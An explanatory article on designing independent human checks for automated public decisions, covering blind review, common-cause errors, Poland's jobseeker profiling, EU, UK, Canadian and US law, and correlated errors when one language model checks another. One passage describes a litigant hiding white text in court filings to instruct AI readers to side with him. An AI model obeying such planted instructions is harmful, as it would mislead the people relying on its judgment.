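# Independent human checks on automated decisions in public systems

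## What an independent human check is

Public bodies use software to decide or recommend who receives a benefit, which scan a doctor should look at again and whether two photographs show the same face. Some of this software is artificial intelligence that has learned from past cases, but much of it applies fixed rules. Either kind can be wrong, so an agency that relies on it needs a way to find out. One way is an independent human check, in which people judge a case, or the system as a whole, by a method that can reach the right answer when the software is wrong.

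In an invented example, a warehouse worker applies for a housing supplement for people who earn less than 1,600 a month. Her payslips show 1,410. The software that reads the scanned payslips misreads the figure as 4,110, so the machine output (the decision, score, match or recommendation that an automated system produces) is a refusal.

In one version of the story, an official opens the case on her screen and sees an income of 4,110, a limit of 1,600, the word "refuse" and a button to approve. She approves the refusal because it follows from these figures, and she may have been perfectly careful. In the other version, a second official receives the payslips, the tenancy agreement and the rules, but does not see the screen. He reads the income as 1,410 and grants the supplement. Because his answer differs from the machine's, a colleague reviews both and decides the case, a step known as arbitration.

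Only the official with the papers made an independent check. He worked under blind review, meaning he had not seen the machine's output, and he went back to the original evidence. The official at the screen relied on the same misread number as the software. A common cause is a single fault that makes both the machine and its check fail, and much of the work of designing a check is looking for common causes. Some remain even for the official with the papers. If the employer printed the wrong wage, or the agency's handbook misstates the law, he and the software will both be wrong. An auditor therefore has to ask which faults a check is independent of.

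The worker suffered a wrongful denial, which means the agency refused something it owed. The opposite error is a wrongful grant, where the agency gives something it does not owe. The catch rate is the share of wrong machine outputs that the check detects, and it can hide a difference between the two kinds of error. Suppose software gets 300 claims wrong, with 250 wrongful denials and 50 wrongful grants, and the check finds 235 of the denials and 5 of the grants. The overall catch rate is 80%, but the rate for wrongful grants is only 10%.

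### Why "human in the loop" is too loose

Both officials would count as a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a person had to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person had to authorise an action; and to machine learning, where people's answers help to train the model. Writers on governance have added "on the loop" for someone who monitors and steps in, and "over the loop" for someone who sets aims and reviews totals. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), each position has a weakness: people who approve every case begin to rubber-stamp as volume rises, monitors become less vigilant, and people who review totals see harm to an individual late.

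Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with a causal test. The person is a gate if no decision can come out without their contribution, and a switch if decisions go out by default but the person can stop or change them. An auditor can apply this test by asking what happens to a claim that nobody touches. But both officials in the invented claim could be gates, since a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". Baum and Laux therefore ask separately whether the person's judgment is "formed independently of the system or through it", and they note that the value of human involvement as an independent check often depends on the answer.

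"Human review" on a risk register can also mean different things. In the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, writes that it can mean that the reviewer can see what matters, that she has a way to verify it, or that her approval stays attached to the version the organisation finally uses. As an example of the last condition failing, he cites a Florida lawyer who told an appeal court that he had removed invented authorities from an AI-generated draft, but that the uncorrected draft had reached the court.

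Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, suspect that the vagueness is convenient. They use "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for claims that a human is in the loop when that person has no evident effect on decisions, and they cite Ben Green's criticism that oversight rules can legitimise flawed algorithms. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", which gives agencies a reason to place a person at the end of the process, even one who does nothing. This is now a less certain way to avoid the article because, as Baum and Laux point out, the EU's Court of Justice held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

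Even a conscientious approver faces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, or overlook a problem it missed, despite having evidence to the contrary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both errors and adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for the result. The EU AI Act names the bias, and according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. The official at the screen had no correct figure to compare with the wrong one, so being aware of the bias would not have helped.

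### Overseers who could override and seldom did

In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, lists twelve assumptions that underlie weak oversight and fail in practice. The document covers rule-based software as well as AI. Two assumptions about the technology are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers foresaw and that it will pass unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and machines work together. Agencies assume that automation leaves human judgment unchanged, that a supervised system no longer counts as automated, that overseers have the authority to override it, that they have the controls to do so, that a person and a machine together do better than either alone, that explanations of the output improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective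 system. The last three are that overseers know what to do, are able to do it and have intentions that fit the role.

Blind review, in which an official works from the original papers without seeing the automated output, addresses some of these problems. It does not depend on the system referring hard cases, and the output cannot sway the official. But it does not help officials who lack the time, training or authority to disagree.

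Poland's job centres lacked all three. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a simple rule-based program, not AI, to sort unemployed people into three "profiles". It scored answers to 24 questions, eight from data already on file and sixteen that a counsellor entered during an interview. The profile determined which help a person could apply for, and job centres had little to offer people in the third profile, roughly a third of the unemployed. Counsellors had the power to change the result, but the EDPS lists several obstacles: heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidance on when to override, a display that made results hard to assess, and some local managers who discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

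*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and an on-screen warning reminded them that the system registered all changes. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the override rate at just under 1 in 100, based on early statistics, and *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) says only that corrections stayed below 4%.

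None of these figures measures the share of wrong profiles that counsellors caught. Counsellors would also have changed few profiles if nearly all had been right, but the job centres' own opinions make that doubtful. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The override count also misses some of the counsellors' influence, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that they sometimes steered the result through the answers they entered. This may have helped the person being interviewed, but an auditor could no longer tell from the file what that person had said. And since the same counsellor entered most of the answers and then judged the result, a misunderstanding in the interview could distort both the profile and the check on it.

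### Six faults, five forms of check

An agency needs to know which faults it is looking for before it can choose a suitable check. The Polish system had several, including inaccurate input. Homelessness was not among the 22 answers to the question about obstacles to work, and counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they ticked something close instead, such as "too much competition". Poland's automated check of health insurance, also ordinary software, made thousands of mistakes because of inaccurate or outdated records, according to GISWatch, a report series on technology and society.

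A wrong rule is harder to see from a single case. Polish law asked for help appropriate to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found in internal documents that the ministry had tuned the formula to produce a preset split of 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. A counsellor looking at one file could not have noticed this. The ministry later quietly changed the target to 15–70–15, and expected this to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed. After any update, intended or not, an auditor should look for the same sign, a shift in results when neither the law nor the claimants have changed.

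The system may also handle one group badly while its average looks acceptable. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the profiling could lead to discrimination, and AlgorithmWatch reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile. Someone may also tamper with what the system reads. Hopkins describes a litigant in Connecticut who hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings, most of it instructing any AI system that read them to agree with him. The text had no effect because the court was not using AI to decide the matter, but the case shows that an official and a machine can receive different information from the same file. Finally, a system can behave differently when someone tests it. If all the claims in an acceptance test arrive in one batch with tidy documents, good results are weak evidence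 that the system will handle later, untidy claims well.

No form of check finds all six.

| Form of check | How it works | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on every case | An official judges each case before the decision takes effect | Single errors in both directions, in time to prevent harm | Faults in anything the official shares with the machine; slow drift |
| Sample re-decision | Officials decide a sample of finished cases afresh from the original evidence and compare the results | The error rate, a wrong rule, drift, and a badly handled group if the sample includes enough of its members | Individual errors outside the sample |
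| Separate record | The agency keeps evidence that the software cannot change | Misread input and tampering, once someone compares | A wrong rule applied to correct facts |
| Planted cases | Testers put cases with a known right answer into the live system or the reviewers' queue, without the system or the reviewers knowing which they are | Inattentive reviewers, drift, and a system that does well only in tests it can recognise | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
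| Appeal | The person affected asks for a new decision | Wrongful denials, and facts that only that person knows | Most wrongful grants; errors the person never hears of |

When an official checks every case, the independence of the check depends largely on what the official sees before deciding. The EDPS distinguishes two ways of applying the "four-eyes principle", under which two people judge a critical decision. In sequence, one operator decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In parallel, each decides without knowing the other's answer. Both arrangements are also possible when one of the two is a machine, but only the parallel one is blind review.

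Sampling is cheaper, but the EDPS objects that it happens after the decision, so people may suffer harm before anyone looks, and that those outside the sample may have no route to redress. Both are good reasons not to rely on sample re-decision alone where a mistake is hard to undo. Neither objection applies to its main use, which is to estimate how often the system is wrong. A count of overrides cannot provide that estimate.

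Hopkins recounts a dispute, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, that shows the value of a separate record. AI-generated court transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had not produced them. Opposing counsel obtained an independent transcript, compared it with the AI-generated ones and found 39 discrepancies. Reading the false transcripts more closely would probably not have revealed the errors, because the transcripts looked authentic.

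Baggage screening has long used planted cases. Software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they found them. The EDPS values the method for keeping operators alert. Testers can also measure the catch rate directly, because they know how many threats were inserted, but the rate holds only for threats that resemble the planted ones.

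Appeals depend on people knowing that there is something to appeal against. Polish jobseekers could not appeal against their profile, though many complained under administrative law. At least one jobseeker whom Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know what the profiles were or which one they had. Someone who receives money by mistake has little reason to complain. An agency that measures its errors by successful appeals will therefore see mostly wrongful denials, and only those of people with the knowledge and stamina to object.

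### The order of the work

An agency has to take some steps early because it cannot make up for them later. It first chooses which decisions need a check, since a second judgment on every claim may cost as much as the software saves. For those decisions, it traces the common causes, meaning the data feeds, handbooks, suppliers and managers that its officials share with the system. It sets up the separate record before the software goes live, because an auditor cannot check payslips two years later if nobody kept them. Then it decides whether the official assesses a case before or after the system does, and what each official may see at that point.

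With that in place, the agency can draw samples and plant test cases to measure its catch rate. Before the first disagreement, it should settle in writing who arbitrates and what happens to the claimant in the meantime. It also has to keep enough staff practiced at deciding cases without the machine. The agency should decide last whether to reduce the check, and for that it needs catch rates for both wrongful grants and wrongful denials, because an override count like the Polish one is not enough.

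## Choosing which decisions need one

Few agencies have enough reviewers to check every automated decision with the same care, so they have to rank the decisions. It helps to ask how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, whether anyone would notice it, and how many cases one fault would affect. An agency should answer these questions separately for errors in each direction, because the answers for a wrongful denial can be the opposite of those for a wrongful grant by the same software.

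Canada has the nearest official model. Federal departments there must complete a questionnaire before launching an automated decision system. The 65 risk questions in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* cover, among other things, effects on rights, health and income, and how lasting and reversible those effects are. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, Level I decisions often have effects that are "reversible and brief", while the effects at Level IV are often "irreversible and perpetual". The government also suggests repeating the assessment more often when a system handles high volumes or affects many people. Its published list of risk areas does not include whether anyone would notice a mistake, which can change the ranking a good deal.

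### The four questions

The official should judge how bad an error would be by its effect on the person it would hurt most, because an average would obscure that harm. Losing 150 a month can lead to eviction for one household even if it would only annoy another.

Correcting a decision does not always undo its harm. *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece by Reuben Steiger in The Contrarian, reports that in 2009 Indiana's automated system cut off the benefits of Omega Young, a cancer patient, for missing an appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. An official choosing which decisions need a human check should ask how long a correction would take and what harm would remain after the agency had paid the arrears.

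Without a check, even a frequent error comes to light only if someone sees the result, has evidence that it is wrong, has a reason to report it and knows where to do so. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a policy paper for the British campaign group Open Rights Group, argues on grounds of fairness that members of the public should not carry the burden of recognising and challenging faulty systems. Many of them also cannot do so, which is a practical reason not to rely on complaints.

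An official who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong, but a software fault can affect cases across the whole agency, and the number grows the longer the fault lasts. Suppose an update makes the software misread 2% of the 20,000 claims an agency decides each month. If someone finds the fault after one month, 400 claims need correcting; after eighteen months, 7,200 do.

Adding up points for each answer, as the Canadian tool does, can hide one very bad answer. The tool's sections on the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 risk points. A system with the maximum in both sections and nothing elsewhere would score 36%, which is Level II, and the April 2023 version of the directive allowed departments to issue Level II decisions without human involvement. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the example shows how much weight the tool gives to matters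 such as data and project details. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points also deducts 15% from its risk score, which is enough to move a system from 55% into Level II. The score is also lower when a department does not know the answer to a question, because it has to select the lowest-scoring option.

With only four questions, an agency can treat "we don't know" as a bad answer and let one very bad answer decide the matter. If an error would do serious, irreversible harm, an official should check every case before the decision takes effect. If nobody would notice the error, the agency should re-decide a sample of finished cases, even if it receives no complaints. If one fault could reach thousands of people, the agency should re-decide a sample soon after launch and another after every update. If an error is minor, easy to correct and obvious to the person affected,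 an appeal route and an occasional sample may be enough. The EDPS (2026) takes a similarly graded approach in its May checklist for human oversight, with "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe oversight processes" for high-risk processing and lighter ones elsewhere.

### Three decisions

The first case is a benefit that software stops by mistake. The harm can be severe, and back payments may come too late to prevent it. The claimant will usually notice that the money has not arrived, but the agency may not notice the mistake. Steiger describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in 2022 when Texas refused them food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, although they qualified for all three. Austin phoned repeatedly and never reached a person who could explain the refusal. Legal-aid lawyers later found that the state's automated eligibility system had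 wrongly denied thousands of people. Each of them could see that something had gone wrong in their own case, but nobody who heard from them connected the cases. An official should therefore check every proposed stop against the original evidence before the payment ends, and someone should count the complaints by cause.

A fault that causes wrongful grants can last for years because recipients seldom complain. One overpayment does little harm, and the agency can ask for the money back, although a family that has spent it may then face a debt it cannot pay. But suppose a fault adds 100 wrongful grants a month, each worth 150 a month and each continuing until someone finds the fault. After two months, the agency has overpaid 45,000. After two years, it has overpaid 4.5 million, a hundred times as much, because it keeps paying the old grants while adding new ones. Regularly checking a sample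 of approved claims could find such a fault early.

Errors that nobody complains about need an independent check most, because the agency lacks even the unreliable signal that complaints provide. Some of these errors are too trivial to matter, but others are serious, and they are not limited to wrongful grants. Someone whom a system ranks low for training or housing may never learn that it ranked them, like the Polish jobseeker who did not know what the profiles were. Checking grants also carries a risk, because officials who keep finding overpayments may ask for stricter software, which can refuse more people who qualify. An agency that samples grants should therefore sample refusals as well and publish both error rates together.

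Wrong face matches have already led to arrests. The harm is severe, and releasing an innocent person does not undo the time he spent in a cell. He knows at once that the police have the wrong man, but they have heard other suspects say the same, and he may not know that software picked him out. Even a small error rate can produce mostly wrong alerts. Suppose cameras compare 100,000 faces with a watchlist, two of the people are on it, and the system recognises both but also wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others. It will raise about twelve alerts, ten of them for the wrong person. Someone therefore has to check every match before the police act on it. This check cannot catch the opposite error, when a wanted person walks past unrecognised, because there is no alert to review. Measuring that error requires a test with people the testers already know are present.

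### Where the law asks for separate verification

Laws on automated decisions often require a person to be involved, but they rarely require that person to check anything independently of the machine. An agency can meet the involvement requirement by having an official read the machine's answer on a screen and approve it.

The EU AI Act requires separate verification only for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces from cameras at a distance. In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, paragraph 5 bars any action or decision on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The article does not define "separately" or prevent both people from seeing the system's match before they compare the photographs, so they could comply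 and still repeat the system's mistake. According to recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, both may work for the same body, and one may be the person who operates the system.

Systems for policing, border checks, migration and asylum are exempt from the duty wherever EU or national law "considers the application of this requirement to be disproportionate". These areas include many of the decisions in which a wrong match would do the most damage. Because the exemption depends on such a law, an auditor should ask a police force that relies on it to name the law.

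The duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation listed as in force (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed it to 2 December 2027. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city could install face recognition in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the two-person rule applies.

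Article 14 requires less for other high-risk systems. The provider must build the system so that overseers can, among other things, "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Polish counsellors also had that power and used it in fewer than one in a hundred cases.

An older American law is closer to an independent check for benefits. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies when agencies compare sets of records by computer, for example benefit rolls with wage records, whether or not the software is AI. An agency must independently verify a match before acting on it against someone. Steiger summarises the act as a ban on cutting people off "without first verifying it and letting them respond". If a wage record showed 4,110 for the warehouse worker with payslips for 1,410, an official would have to find out what she really earned from something other than that record.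 Steiger calls the federal protections "sound on paper but almost never enforced", because they have force mainly when someone sues. He gives no figures, but his claim is a good reason for auditors to look for evidence of verification in the case files rather than accept a policy that promises it.

### Where the law asks for a person

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Where it permits one, the person affected can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Postponing the AI Act's duties does not suspend Article 22, because the amended Act leaves the GDPR's rules in place.

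An agency cannot avoid the article by adding a token official, since European regulators' guidelines do not accept rubber-stamping as meaningful review, according to PlainStamp's unofficial summary, *EU GDPR Article 22*. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority went further. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the authority expects assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. An assessor who did so would have a chance of finding the misread payslip. But she may still have seen the machine's answer first, and the guidance interprets the GDPR without adding a duty of blind review.

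The word "solely" in Article 22 causes another difficulty. Palmiotto (2024), who examined automated systems in migration and asylum, argues that the legal definitions fit poorly where software assists officials rather than replacing them. An official's decision can fall outside Article 22 even when the software has shaped most of what she knows about the case.

On 5 February 2026, the UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new articles are not retroactive (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). According to the law firm Wiggin, the rules apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", and strict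 limits remain for especially sensitive data. For most other data, an agency may automate the decision if it tells the person about it and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The human check may therefore come only after the decision, and only if the person asks, in which case it will not catch errors that nobody notices.

The ICO published an updated draft of its guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the old version will stay available until the consultation is over and the new one is finished. In May, a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit framework, is more useful to an auditor. In it, the ICO expects organisations to assess regularly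 where human review is most appropriate, and reviewers to have "authority and independence to challenge decisions", including reporting lines that let them influence senior managers. A reviewer can have this independence from superiors and still read every machine output before forming a view.

Canada bases the human role in an automated decision on the decision's impact level. In the April 2023 version of the directive, decisions at Levels I and II may be made "without direct human involvement", while at Levels III and IV "The final decision must be made by a human." The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The assessment tool's May 2026 page still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with impact, but departments should take the exact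 wording from the current appendix. Neither the quoted Level III and IV rule nor the level system requires the human to work from separate evidence.

The directive avoids the problem with "solely" because it applies even when an officer makes the final decision, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. It also covers ordinary rule-based software that assists or replaces judgment, but the guide excludes software that merely calculates or applies plain criteria from legislation. A program that compares income with a legal limit could therefore be exempt, even though one coding mistake could affect every claimant. An agency that used the fourth question would still check that program.

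In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets minimum practices for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They apply to "high-impact AI", which, according to a summary by ML Strategies, includes AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about civil rights, access to housing and other programs, or health. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven practices, including "additional human oversight, intervention, and accountability". Another is a remedy for people harmed by a decision, with timely human review and a chance to appeal, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In a summary by the software company FairNow, independent review is part of testing and impact assessment, so an independent expert could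 approve a system before launch without any independent person ever reviewing an individual claim.

Under M-25-21, an agency must pause or stop high-impact AI that does not comply, the National Law Review reports, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice if the agency publishes the waiver. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the memo and its predecessor under President Biden to the same decade of advocacy, so some of its requirements have already survived a change of government. Still, a memo is easier to replace than a statute, so an auditor should confirm that M-25-21 is current before citing it. A statute, the PACT Act, also covers veterans' claims and includes a principle against end-to-end automation.

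| Rule, with its status in 2026 | Who must check | Before or after the decision | Is independence required? | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5); applies from 2 December 2027 | At least two competent people | Before | "Separately verified", but not blind to the match | Police, migration, border and asylum uses where a law considers the duty disproportionate; many older systems until August 2030 |
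| US Computer Matching Act, 1988 | The agency | Before an adverse action | Yes, verification must be independent | Decisions that do not rest on a computer match |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A person with a meaningful role | Before, to stay outside the article; otherwise after, on request | No, though Dutch guidance looks beyond the algorithm's inputs | Decisions with meaningful human involvement |
| UK Articles 22A–22D; in force since 5 February 2026, guidance in draft | A person who can intervene | Usually after, on request | Not in the articles; the ICO expects reviewers free to challenge | Decisions with meaningful human involvement or without significant effects |
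| Canada's directive; amended June 2025, levels as in the 2023 version | A human decision-maker at Levels III and IV | Before | Not for single decisions | Canada Revenue Agency, armed forces, national security systems, unmodified systems from before April 2020, plain legislated rules |
| US memorandum M-25-21; confirm that it is current | Human overseers, and reviewers on appeal | Both | For testing and impact assessment | AI that is not high-impact; practices that the agency has waived |

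Most of these duties protect people the agency has decided against, so they do little to reveal wrongful grants. However, Canada's directive requires departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, and M-25-21, according to a second summary on Mondaq, calls for "ongoing monitoring and periodic human review of the AI". An agency could check a sample of approved claims under either duty, but neither requires it to.

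## Making the check independent of the machine

Most of these laws require a person but not an independent one, so an agency has to work out for itself how much its check shares with the software. A short calculation shows why this matters. The chance that a wrong decision gets past the check is

*chance that an error passes = chance that the machine is wrong × chance that the reviewer is wrong, given that the machine is wrong*

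Suppose the software gets 5% of claims wrong. If the reviewer misses 20% of those errors, 1% of all claims go out wrong (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). If she misses 80%, the agency is paying for a review that only lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%.

The last factor in the formula is one minus the catch rate. People easily confuse it with the reviewer's ordinary error rate, which can be much lower. A reviewer may decide 95% of claims correctly and still miss most of the machine's errors if the claims that mislead the machine also mislead her.

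Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, written ρ (rho). At 0, the two judges' errors are unrelated. At 1, two judges who err equally often are wrong on exactly the same claims. If each is wrong with probability p, then

*chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

If a machine and a human reviewer are each wrong on 5% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 1.7% (0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475). In 10,000 claims, that means about 168 shared errors instead of 25. The reviewer then catches about two-thirds of the machine's errors instead of 95%, although her accuracy across all claims has not changed. An auditor who tests her on random claims would record 95% accuracy in both cases, so he has to test her on claims that the machine got wrong.

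If two judges both get a yes-or-no decision wrong, they give the same answer, so no disagreement reveals the error. When the decision is an amount of money, they can both be wrong and still differ, which at least sends the claim to arbitration.

Adding reviewers does little to correct a fault they share with the software. Suppose 1% of claims rest on an outdated wage record that the software and every reviewer use, and each of them errs independently on 4% of the rest. Even if every disagreement ends in the right answer, about 1.16% of claims are decided wrongly with one reviewer and 1.01% with two. Adding still more reviewers could not bring the figure below 1%. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states this limit as a general rule for duplicated equipment.

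Accidents in aviation and spaceflight have shown that duplicated parts can share faults. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) explains that engineers calculate the reliability of duplicated parts by multiplying their chances of failure, so two parts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance give a system with a 1 in 100 million chance. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash and lost all four engines. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both ran the same software, which failed on the same oversized number. One remedy Downer discusses is to test the two parts together and count how often both fail. An agency can do the same with its software and its reviewers.

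### Programs that failed together

Using different software for the backup seems an improvement on Ariane 5, whose backup ran the same software as the primary. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

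Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it had passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

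Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the test cases. The paper's statistics imply that this would have happened in about 126 cases if the failures had been independent. In two of those 1,255 cases, eight programs failed together.

One Irvine program was right in 99.9% of all the tests, but it failed every one of the 323 tests that a particular Virginia program failed. It would have been close to useless as a check on the Virginia program.

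About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Neither mistake came from the specification. Several of the faults made by the most experienced real-time programmer also appeared in other people's programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, their answers were very similar.

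Knight and Leveson suggest, as one hypothesis, that some problems are harder for everyone. This probably applies to benefit claims too. A claimant with three part-time jobs and irregular hours is harder to assess than one with a single salary, whether software or an official does the assessing. An agency should therefore measure its catch rate separately for difficult claims.

The experiment was limited to short programs, of 327 to 1,004 lines, that all solved one problem, and most of the students who wrote them had little work experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still help, though less than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities would suggest. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight &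 Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions of the same one.

### A second AI as the check

An agency that finds human reviewers slow may want to use one company's language model to check another's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

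To turn these percentages into the share of the first model's errors that a second model would miss, the agency also needs to know how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. If it is wrong half the time, and 60% of those wrong answers match the first model's, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. When the only possible decisions are grant or refuse, two wrong answers always match, so it would miss half.

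Random choice is also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one that accounts for how often other models give the same wrong answer to a question. This helps researchers find models that are unusually alike. It makes no difference to the claimant, whose claim is still refused whether the two models agreed because they are related or because the question was misleading.

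Buying from a different company helps only to a limited extent. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A procurement officer should therefore ask which model a product is built on rather than rely on the seller's name.

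Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to an official's work. Twenty models rated how well CVs suited job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may reflect the human raters' own quirks, since suitability is a matter of opinion.

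*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, from earlier research on different questions. Forecasts are probabilities, so these figures do not transfer directly to yes-or-no decisions. But if two judges each erred in 5% of cases and their errors had a correlation of 0.77, the average among these models, both would be wrong in 3.9% of cases, and the second would catch only about a fifth of the first one's errors.

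Taking a majority vote among models does not solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give. An agency could make use of those answers by sending every claim on which the models disagree to an official, provided this does not leave her with most of the claims.

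The agency should not use the second model to estimate how often the first one is wrong. Kim and colleagues marked one model's answers against another's and found that this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marker, because it counted shared errors as correct. An agency that uses a stronger model to audit a weaker one is therefore likely to report too few errors. It needs some cases whose right answers people have established from the evidence.

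None of these experiments used benefit claims, so until an agency has measured what share of its own known errors a second AI catches, it is sensible to assume that the second AI shares many of the first one's blind spots. A second AI can inexpensively flag possible errors, but it does not replace the official who checks the payslips.

### How a common cause gets in

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by looking for ways duplicate parts could fail together and changing the design to prevent it. An agency can do the same by tracing everything that reaches both the software and the reviewer.

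An independent check can start with the data. In the hypothetical housing claim, the original payslip was enough to expose the scanning error. If the payslip itself is wrong, someone has to look at a source outside the file, such as the worker's bank statements.

A summary can be a common cause of error even when every figure in it is correct. Suppose the software condenses a 40-page file into one page and leaves out a letter in which the claimant reports that her lodger has moved out. The official has no reason to look for a letter she doesn't know exists. If the post room listed every document on arrival, the official would at least know how many there should be.

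The screen's design can also steer the reviewer towards the machine's answer. It may show the recommended answer in green, or allow approval in one click but require a written explanation for anything else, as the Polish profiling system did. Putting a second person at the same screen does not help much, because both are open to the same automation bias.

Training can make officials' judgments and the software's decisions depend on each other. New officials may learn the job from the software's past decisions, and the software may be trained on officials' past decisions. If officials wrongly counted child maintenance as income for ten years, a system trained on their files will probably do so too. The officials and the system will then agree, and their agreement will look like evidence that the decisions are correct.

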